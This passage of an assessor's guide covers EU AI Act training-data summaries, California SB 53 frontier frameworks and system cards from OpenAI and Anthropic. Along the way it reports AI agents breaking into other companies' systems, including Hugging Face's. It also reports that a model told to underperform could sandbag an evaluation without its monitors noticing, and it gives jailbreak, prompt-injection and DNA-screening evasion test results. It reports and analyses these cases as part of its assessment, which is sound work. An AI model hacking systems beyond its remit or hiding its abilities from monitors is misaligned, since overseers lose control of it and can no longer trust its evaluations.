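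Blankvoort and colleagues also counted the template's optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers who volunteer more. Under this rule, a summary that meets every legal requirement could still lose points. The AI Accountability Lab does not seem to apply the rule every time. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic 100% for clarity on crawling, although Anthropic left out the optional comments, which are worth 60 points for clarity in the published weights.

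The August evaluation of Apertus 1.5 has bigger problems. The model's developers answered "yes" on both crawling and synthetic data and gave no details on either. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) scored them 2.35% for transparency on crawling but 100% on synthetic data. According to the paper, the overall score is the average of the section scores, which would be 83%, but the lab published 54.24%. It seems to have added up the weighted points from all sections instead, so crawling, which has many heavily weighted questions, lowered the total. As a result, Claude Opus 5, for which Anthropic names one public dataset, scored 56.45%, slightly higher than Apertus 1.5, for which the developers name 18.

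By December the lab had raised Apertus 1.5 to B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness. The published grades alone don't show whether the developers corrected the document or the lab changed its scoring. Anyone who quotes a grade should give its date and save the evaluation page along with the summary.

Claude Opus 5 scored 100% for correctness on private data, user data and synthetic data, but the evaluators had no access to Anthropic's data. They could establish only that the answers contained no visible error, so the score is not evidence that the answers are true.

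A high grade doesn't indicate that a model is capable either. Apertus has one of the highest grades on the list, but according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Federico Magnolfi of the company Artificialy estimated that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch. A high grade also doesn't indicate that a model is safe, since none of the 242 questions is about dangerous capabilities.

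An assessor can still save time by using the lab's work. The completeness scores for individual sections are more useful than the letter grades because they show which fields a developer left vague. Claude Opus 5, for example, scores 18% for completeness on public datasets and 74% on general information. For a finding on capabilities, it would make sense to keep the lab's questions but change the weights, so that the date of the latest data has a weight far greater than 1.

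### Replies from developers and the AI Office

Developers have said little in public about the quality of their summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues contacted four of the first developers, and only the Apertus team had replied by the time they wrote. The team accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary. In January, when the large companies had published nothing, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required. OpenAI now states on its help pages that it publishes its summaries in accordance with Article 53(1)(d), so it evidently considers a summary that lists no crawled domains to be sufficient.

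The Commission's written position is that developers must fill in the template accurately, comprehensively and in good faith. The AI Office can check whether they have done so, order corrections, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not check work by work whether particular content was in the training data, so even a summary it accepts is the developer's own account.

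These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, reports that the office is also investigating whether providers are complying with the duty to publish summaries.

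In the better-known investigation, the office is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report relayed in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). Fines of any kind may be some way off. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the rules of procedure were still a draft in October and would let the office restart the five-year time limit for fines with each of several investigative steps. No fine over a training-data summary was publicly known by early December. An assessor should not take the absence of a penalty as a sign that the office found a summary adequate.

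### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, is separate from SB 53. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish documentation, but it requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic as general, with no details of particular datasets.

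The blog post *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticizes both California's law and Anthropic's response to it. Developers have to give the date when they began to use a dataset, which matters little. They don't have to report whether the data contain information about biological weapons or material related to model benchmarks, or what specific steps they took to filter such content out. An assessor would want these facts, and the EU template doesn't directly cover them either. The Californian documents are still worth saving because they give an assessor a second account of the same company's data to compare with the European one.

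## Reading a frontier AI framework

A training-data summary describes something the developer has already done, while a frontier AI framework mostly describes how the developer will look for dangerous capabilities and how it will respond if it finds them. The value of these promises as evidence depends heavily on their wording.

### What SB 53 asks for

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The law, in AGORA's copy, lists ten topics and requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one, but it sets no standard for the answers. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. The document shows how much discretion the law leaves to developers.

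| Topic in SB 53 | What OpenAI writes |
|---|---|
| Use of national, international and industry standards | Its approach draws on several, including the international standard ISO 42001 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control; none for harmful manipulation |
| Mitigations | "Appropriate" measures, tailored to the model's capability and release |
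| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | A documented justification of why the risk is acceptable |
| Third parties who assess risks and mitigations | OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts |
| Updates, and how the developer decides that a model is substantially modified | A yearly assessment and a changelog; no definition of a substantial modification |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Encryption, monitoring, detailed logs, approval by several people |
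| Critical safety incidents | A separate response plan, described in outline |
| Internal governance | The responsible companies and committees, with further detail in another document |
| Risks from internal use | Covered "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight |

The answer on model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could use to run it) is fairly specific, but the one on third parties doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. Both appear to satisfy the law, since it requires only a description. An assessor can quickly check whether a framework covers all ten topics, but shouldn't conclude from this that the company handles any of them well.

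### Turning a framework into a list of commitments

To use a framework as evidence, an assessor has to take it apart. One row per promise in a spreadsheet is enough:

1. Copy the exact words. A sentence with two promises gets two rows.
2. Note the strength. "Must", "shall" and "will" are firm, "aim to", "expect" and "strive" express an intention, and "may" leaves the company free to do nothing.
3. Note the trigger, and who decides whether it has occurred.
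4. Note the consequence, meaning what the company then has to do.
5. Ask what an outsider would see if the company broke the promise.

The rows below come from OpenAI's framework and from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary document.

| Promise | Strength | Trigger | Consequence | Could an outsider detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI may seek input from outside experts | Optional | None | None | No, because nothing would count as one |
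| OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable | Firm | OpenAI judges the risk too high | No release without further safeguards | No, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable |
| OpenAI publishes and justifies material changes to its framework | Firm | A material change | A changelog entry within 30 days | Yes, with saved copies, unless the dispute is over "material" |
| OpenAI assesses its framework every 12 months | Firm | The date | An assessment | No, because OpenAI doesn't promise to publish it |
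| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models | Firm | Three to six months since the last one | A public report | Yes |
| Anthropic gets an outside review of a Risk Report | Firm | The report covers a "highly capable" model and has important redactions | A public review | Partly, because Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold |
| Anthropic briefly justifies each redaction | Intention | A redaction | A short explanation | A missing explanation would be visible, but wouldn't break the promise |
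| Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees | Firm | A finished report | Internal access | No, but employees could |

Six of these eight promises are firm, but an outsider could reliably detect a breach of only two, both of them promises to publish something by a deadline. OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk matters far more for safety, but it is nearly impossible to check because the company both sets the limit and measures the risk.

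A vague adjective can weaken a commitment even when the verb is firm. A company that "will apply appropriate safeguards" has promised about as much as one that "may apply safeguards", because the company decides what is appropriate. Sentences in the present tense are harder to classify. When OpenAI writes that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations", it could be making a promise or only describing what it was doing in May 2026. It is safer to record such sentences as descriptions and keep the original tense in any quotation.

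Thresholds need the same treatment. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons begins when a model gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Two competent testers could disagree about whether the same results show meaningful help. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more precise. A model can cross it by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, but only Anthropic has the information to check that.

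### How 12 frameworks scored

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, have already done much of this reading. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised March 2026) covers the 12 companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, and others, which adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. Scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary answer, and a commitment worded as "we may consider"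 scores lower than one worded as "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
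| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
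| Every peer's best practice combined | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

The last row is for an imaginary company that copied the best answer to each criterion from its peers. It would score 51%, almost three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting what others already promise. The true figure is probably higher. The combined score for analysing risks is given as 28%, the same as OpenAI's own, but on one criterion in that group, the security a dangerous model would need, G42 scored 90% and OpenAI only 10%. Combining their best answers must therefore give more than 28%, and every 10 points added to that group would raise the overall score by 2.5 points.

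A company could score low on a subject that its policy addressed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the same companies' policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for its commitment to halt. Meta's commitment applied only to models that "uniquely enable" a threat, a test that depends on what other technology already allows. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily" shut a system down, yet it scored 50%, the same as OpenAI, which had committed to halting development at its highest threshold. An assessor would want to distinguish between these two policies, so the quotations are more useful than the scores. Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, and these could fill many rows of the spreadsheet.

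Some gaps are nearly universal:

- No company scored above 10% for a process to discover kinds of risk that it had not already listed.
- None stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.
- None set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions).
- All 12 scored 0% for a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

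A gap of this kind in one company's framework is therefore not a sign that the company is unusually careless. Companies differ more on security measures. Amazon scored 74% for almost three pages that name specific encryption standards, while xAI and Naver scored 0%. Companies also differ on how often they promise to test. Anthropic scored 100% and Naver 90%, but seven companies scored 10% or less.

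### What the scores cover

Stelling and colleagues say that they scored documents, not practice, so a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one with a short framework. They also gave credit for having a process regardless of its quality, so a company could earn points for a threshold that it set far too high. This helps explain why their results differ from other rankings. They put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

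SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for G42's scores, but an assessor who cites those scores should mention the connection. The reviewers checked existing scores instead of scoring the frameworks from scratch, so small gaps, such as the one point between Anthropic and OpenAI, don't justify ranking one company above another.

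The scores also go out of date. For Anthropic, the researchers used version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July, so the 34% is a score for a policy that is no longer in force. Assessors should not guess at an adjusted score. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which would probably lower its score, but added Risk Reports, which might raise it. For the other companies, METR's list from December 2025 is a good starting point, and includes, for example, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. An assessor should compare each listed version with the company's current one before quoting a score.

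A bigger problem for anyone using SB 53 is that the two highest scores, 34% and 33%, are for voluntary documents rather than the frameworks the companies must follow under the law. Anthropic had already published a separate framework for SB 53, but Stelling and colleagues scored its voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. OpenAI published its SB 53 framework only after the revised study came out.

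### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remained in place as a voluntary policy. The table compares version 3.4 of the policy with the compliance framework as Anthropic described it in July 2026.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
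|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Framework for SB 53 and other regulation |
| Risks with thresholds or tiers | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| What follows from a threshold | Anthropic's own plan, next to more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry | An "approach to mitigations" |
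| Also covers | Risk Reports, a roadmap of safety goals, outside review | Protection of model weights, response to safety incidents |

Even the term "catastrophic risk" means different things in Anthropic's voluntary policy and in SB 53. In the policy, Anthropic uses it for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and expressly leaves SB 53's definition to separate documents. An incident that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic under the law but fall well short of the policy's meaning. An assessor who quotes a statement about catastrophic risk therefore has to say which document it comes from.

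Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sets out the objections of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy because the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them. On this view, the law can enforce only Anthropic's vague commitments, because the company made its detailed ones in the voluntary policy. Gallagher adds that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, since the company designed the framework to be easy to meet.

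Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) gives a different account, describing the compliance framework as growing out of practices the company had followed for years. The voluntary policy is for what Anthropic believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. A company might well want to keep such a policy separate so it can experiment.

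The two accounts are compatible, and SB 53 encourages the split. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Each specific promise in the binding document therefore adds legal risk that a vague one mostly avoids. This gives companies a legal reason to keep that document vague, whatever they think about safety.

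The compliance framework does, however, cover more kinds of risk than the voluntary policy. Since version 3.0, the voluntary policy has had no threshold for cyberattacks, so someone assessing Claude's cyber risks would have to start with the compliance framework. A reader can use the procedure above to check whether the framework's tiers have consequences, by looking for a sentence on what Anthropic will do when a model reaches each tier.

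OpenAI's documents show a similar pattern. Its legal framework and its voluntary Preparedness Framework define the upper two levels of biological and chemical risk in almost the same words. The Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards before deployment at the "High" level, and during development as well at the "Critical" level. The legal framework lists the tiers with examples but gives no safeguards for each one, so only OpenAI's general promise about unacceptable risk applies. The criticism of Anthropic is therefore partly a criticism of how companies respond to this kind of law.

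Anthropic also argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew, but this holds only for commitments in the legal framework. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It announced the change and gave its reasons, but SB 53's duty to justify changes did not apply because the commitment was in a voluntary policy. A finding can accurately say that Anthropic has a voluntary policy of publishing Risk Reports, but not that SB 53 requires it to publish them.

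### Should the law prescribe the answers?

Critics object that SB 53 lacks both standards and checks. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles of AI governance, found that it matched them only partially or vaguely, and concluded that it provides "disclosure of intent" where verified compliance is needed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) focuses on enforcement, which it predicts will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

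Gallagher argues that better checks would achieve little without better content, because an auditor can only hold a company to what it has written. The proposed remedy is similar to financial accounting in the United States, where the rules are written by an expert nonprofit under a federal regulator's supervision, not by the companies being audited. For AI, Gallagher points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the methods.

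Gallagher reports that the policy writer Dean Ball considers it arguably a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe content, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and technologists should take the lead. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter, argued similarly in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, where it proposed minimum standards that could adapt while safety practices are at an early stage. There is also a political argument for the law's openness, since a stricter SB 53 might have failed and produced no frameworks at all. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while the most demanding bills failed.

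Ball's argument is strongest on technical details. Anthropic's older policy specified safeguards two levels ahead, and the company later called this too rigid. OpenAI still has no tiers for harmful manipulation and doubts that tests before deployment are the best way to address it. If a legislature had set thresholds for these risks in 2025, it might well have set the wrong ones. Gallagher concedes that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, so the remaining disagreement is over whether anyone besides the companies can write them yet.

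According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since crossing a threshold could have forced a costly slowdown. He did not think that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Still, a law that attached strict consequences to thresholds would create the same pressure at every company, unless someone else did the measuring. A later Anthropic proposal for federal rules lists testing models for catastrophic risk and licensing evaluators among the possible functions of a federal regime.

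Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. The code lets each company choose its own thresholds but, as METR quotes it, requires tiers that are measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI wrote its legal framework for both the code and SB 53. The measurability rule seems to have had little effect, since OpenAI calls its cyber thresholds "measurable" but defines them with phrases such as "substantial capability uplift".

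The rule about an unreached tier is more useful to an assessor. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. If that level corresponds to the top cyber tier in OpenAI's legal framework, as the Critical level for biological threats does to the top biological tier, the May 2026 version of the framework has no cyber tier above Astra. An assessor could ask OpenAI whether it has added one. SB 53 gives no basis for that question, because it allows a company to have several tiers but doesn't require any of them to lie beyond its current models.

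## Reading a transparency report on a new model

A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. The report covers only that model, unlike a framework, which covers all of the developer's frontier models. Of the documents that the EU and California now require companies to publish, only the transparency report must include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

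### Two tiers of disclosure

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out SB 53's rules for the report. Every frontier developer has to publish a few basic facts, which reveal little about risk but have some uses. An assessor can use the release date to work out which version of the developer's framework applied to the model. The report lists the modalities of the model's output, while the EU's training-data summary lists those of its training data, so the two lists can differ. The report only has to include "generally applicable" restrictions on use, so a company that relaxes them for selected customers doesn't have to mention it there.

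Large frontier developers must add summaries of four more things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the company carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- the other steps the company took to meet the framework's requirements for this model.

The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for a summary. The report covers assessments the company carried out under its own framework, so it can omit risks that the framework leaves out. OpenAI's framework, for example, has no thresholds for harmful manipulation, so if a report doesn't mention that subject, the omission isn't evidence of a good result. A company can also lawfully answer "none" to the question about third parties.

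### The system card as the report

The large developers were publishing system cards long before SB 53 allowed a card to serve as the transparency report, so the information an assessor gets depends mostly on each company's reporting habits.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, covers subjects such as teenage users, health questions and hallucinations before catastrophic risk. The chapter on catastrophic risk, called "Preparedness", has the results SB 53 is mainly about and starts on page 71, according to the contents list. None of the first ten chapter titles mentions languages, output modalities or intended uses, so readers have to search for these basic facts too. For GPT-6.2, two and a half months later, OpenAI moved the preparedness assessment up to the second chapter.

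A card can also change after release. By 29 September, OpenAI had logged six updates to the Astra card. It corrected the scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the test wrongly. It rewrote a section on how the model reasons about being graded and removed a chart from it. It also added appendices on its personal agents and on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so someone searching for a "GPT-6 Luna system card" could wrongly conclude that OpenAI hadn't published one. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. A citation should give the date of the version as well as the date of the card.

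### GPT-6.2 Astra, field by field

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November together with the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day, so it met the deadline. The table sorts the answers in the main fields into the categories introduced earlier, which are commitments, descriptions and results.

| Field in SB 53 | What OpenAI published | Kind | Use to an assessor |
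|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 17 November 2026 | Description | Fixes which framework applied |
| Intended uses | "Your hardest projects", with an emphasis on professional work, coding and computer use | Description | Very little |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Tests of biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities | Description | Shows which risks OpenAI looked for |
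| Results | Critical for cybersecurity; High for biology and chemistry; High for self-improvement | Result | The most valuable line in the card |
| Third-party evaluators | Among others, the UK AI Security Institute and Sequitur Research | Description | A list of people to ask |
| Other steps | Its "strongest safeguards yet", with tighter internal security | Description | Little without the details of each safeguard |

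The intended uses come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and are advertising. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes in full the passage of the card that contains the ratings.

None of these answers is a commitment. OpenAI makes most of its promises in its frameworks, and those in its cards tend to be vague. In the Astra card, for example, OpenAI plans to share more about its monitoring "in the future".

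A High or Critical rating is informative because OpenAI has a reason not to give one lightly. The rating obliges the company to add safeguards, which cost money and annoy customers. Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, gives OpenAI credit for admitting the self-improvement rating "rather than dodging". But a company also has some reason to give a high rating, since calling its model dangerously good at hacking tells customers that the model is good at computer security.

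Each rating below the top level also includes a negative result, which is easy to miss. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology, which means it judged that the model was not Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves the Critical rating but isn't confident, partly because a model might do badly on purpose. This worry has some basis. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. OpenAI also reports in the Astra card that the earlier model, when told to underperform in an evaluation, could do so without the monitors noticing. That model was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that any model has hidden its abilities on its own initiative. But it does raise the chance that a test wrongly clears a dangerous model, which makes every "not Critical" rating weaker evidence of safety.

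OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it is deploying *externally* that meets the High threshold for self-improvement, so an internal model may have met it earlier. An assessor could write that OpenAI first released a model at this level in November 2026, but not that it had no such model before then.

It is also unclear which framework the results belong to. SB 53 calls for assessments under OpenAI's legal framework, but the three ratings use the levels of its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The difference hardly matters for biological and chemical weapons, where the two frameworks nearly match. But the legal framework also has tiers for loss of control, which none of the three ratings covers. The most likely place to find an assessment of that risk is the card's chapter on alignment and monitorability.

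### What outside evaluators were given

SB 53 requires disclosure of the "extent" of third-party involvement, which a list of names doesn't show. The Astra card's table of contents has separate entries for the UK AI Security Institute's work on alignment, its work on monitorability, and tests by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models for deception. The Apollo section and the next chapter both begin on page 43, so the card covers Apollo's tests in less than a page.

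Evaluators sometimes publish their own accounts, which can be more useful for this field. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested the model for OpenAI, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes the dates. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

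SecureBio also lists the variants it tested, which readers need to know to make sense of its results. One test measures whether an agent can get dangerous DNA orders past the screening software of companies that make DNA. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models in the same condition had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout. A special variant without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the task. These figures are all correct, but the same model can look harmless or alarming depending on the variant tested.

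The sequence is more useful to an assessor than any single score because it is evidence that outside testing changed the product before release. A sentence such as "we worked with external experts" cannot establish that.

### Checking a result against a reporting standard

Two published standards can help an assessor see what is missing from a test result. McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 for chemical and biological tests in developers' reports. It covers, among other things, how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and what human performance they compared the model with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers evaluations of every kind. Its five-part checklist follows an evaluation from design to publication and draws on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations.

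Both checklists are long, but four questions are enough for a first reading: under what conditions did the model take the test, how hard did the testers try to draw out its abilities, how many cases did the test include, and who judged the answers? The table applies three of these questions to tests in OpenAI's two cards, using the company's own descriptions.

| Test | Conditions | Number of cases | Judge |
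|---|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra: safe answers to difficult requests | Model alone, without the surrounding safeguards | No number in the description | OpenAI's safety policies are the standard, but it names no judge |
| Static jailbreak test, GPT-6 Astra | Model alone, against prompts written by other AI models | No number, but confidence intervals | No judge named |
| Bio-Probe, GPT-6.2: predicting which hypotheses an experiment will support | Model sees a hypothesis and the background to the experiment | 21 experimental results from seven academics | The real outcomes |

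If a company gives a success rate *p* and a 95% confidence interval that extends *h* on either side, but not the number of test cases, a reader can estimate that number as roughly *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96/*h*)². A refusal rate of 95%, plus or minus 2 points, would imply about 0.95 × 0.05 × (1.96/0.02)², or 456 prompts. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. If many are variations on the same trick, the test is weaker than one with 456 independent prompts.

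Bio-Probe shows why the number matters. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of it as an internal, exploratory test built on results that the academics haven't yet made public. Using unpublished results is a clever way to keep the answers out of the training data, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test while the data are private. If predictions were simply counted as right or wrong and the model got 15 of 21 right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 86%, so the model might be excellent or might be guessing. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the results come from only seven people.

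Test conditions can also favor one model in a comparison. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the static test, the attacking models were told to write prompts that worked on earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says those models' low scores were to be expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. This is a sensible check on whether Astra had merely learned to recognize one attacker's style, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage. OpenAI's second test is better evidence because the attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns. Astra also did better than earlier models on that test.

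The unit of measurement matters as much. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that the share of these attacks Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But these are averages per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 19% chance (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, and one who made 1,000 would have an 88% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, so these chances are rough estimates. For the multi-turn jailbreak test, OpenAI reports a stricter measure, which counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of a given number of attempts.

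The effort to draw out abilities is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. Testers can give a model better tools, more time or more attempts, and a low score may only mean that they didn't. A score also depends on how testers count refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, where the expert baseline is 21.6%, but SecureBio leaves out the questions that the model refused to answer. That is the right choice for measuring what the model knows, but the resulting score doesn't measure how much help an ordinary user gets.

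AI evaluations commonly omit details of this kind. Reuel and colleagues checked more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and developers gave 0.0%.

These figures need some caution. The standard is strict, since a result fails if a single setting is missing. The results also come from a community database, and some settings missing from it may appear in the developers' own reports. Most of the 635 benchmarks measure ordinary abilities, so the figures don't directly measure how well companies report on dangerous ones. Still, the figures mean that an assessor who finds a setting missing from one company's card learns almost nothing about that company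 in particular.

### OpenAI's results beside Anthropic's

Assessors will usually want to compare one company's model with another's, but they can't compare any of OpenAI's three ratings directly with a rating from Anthropic.

A statement that "both models reached the second-highest level" would be meaningless because OpenAI and Anthropic define their categories and levels differently. OpenAI rates biological and chemical weapons together, while Anthropic's compliance framework also puts radiological and nuclear weapons in the same group. Both have levels for cyberattacks, but each company defines its own. OpenAI describes its Critical level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. Anthropic's cost-based threshold for automated research also measures something different from OpenAI's High rating for self-improvement.

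Individual tests allow a little more comparison between companies. Turner and SecureBio name 11 biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI built two of these, Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench, for its own use, so other companies can't report scores on them. SecureBio's summary directly compares Claude models with GPT-6.2 Astra on two of the 11. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are level at the top of the virology chart, and the chart of refusal rates in the DNA-screening test includes Claude Opus 5. Both comparisons exist because SecureBio, an outside group, tested both companies' models.

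Two companies' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. In the data that Reuel and colleagues collected, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its scores generally shouldn't be compared even with those in its own earlier cards, because the tests and graders change. It reruns older models for the comparisons it prints, and an assessor should use those figures instead of the ones in the earlier cards.

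### Redactions and internal use

As with any document under SB 53, a company that redacts a transparency report must justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. An outsider can't demand the full text, but an investigator could still ask for it long after the model has been replaced.

The redaction rules matter less for transparency reports than they seem to. The law requires only summaries, so a company can leave out an inconvenient test without redacting anything, and it doesn't have to explain the omission as it would a redaction. An assessor should note any redactions but shouldn't assume that a report without them is complete.

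Little is public about the risks of using a model inside the company. Large developers send summaries of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the summaries are confidential, so outsiders don't learn what risks a company found or which unreleased models it assessed. This section of the law doesn't prohibit a company from publishing the same summary itself.

OpenAI voluntarily included a short chapter on internal deployment in the Astra card, where it explains that its Preparedness Framework required safeguards even for use by its own staff. OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and again when it realized that Astra might reach the Critical level. It encrypted copies of the model, monitored all tool use, and paused work that didn't meet the new rules. It also made Astra pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and restricted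 access at first.

This is more than the law requires, and some of it is against OpenAI's interest to admit. But the chapter describes safeguards and gives no risk assessment results. It also leaves out when internal use began, how much work OpenAI paused, and what the alignment tests found before staff got access. An assessor can cite the chapter as OpenAI's account of its precautions, but not as evidence that the internal use was safe.

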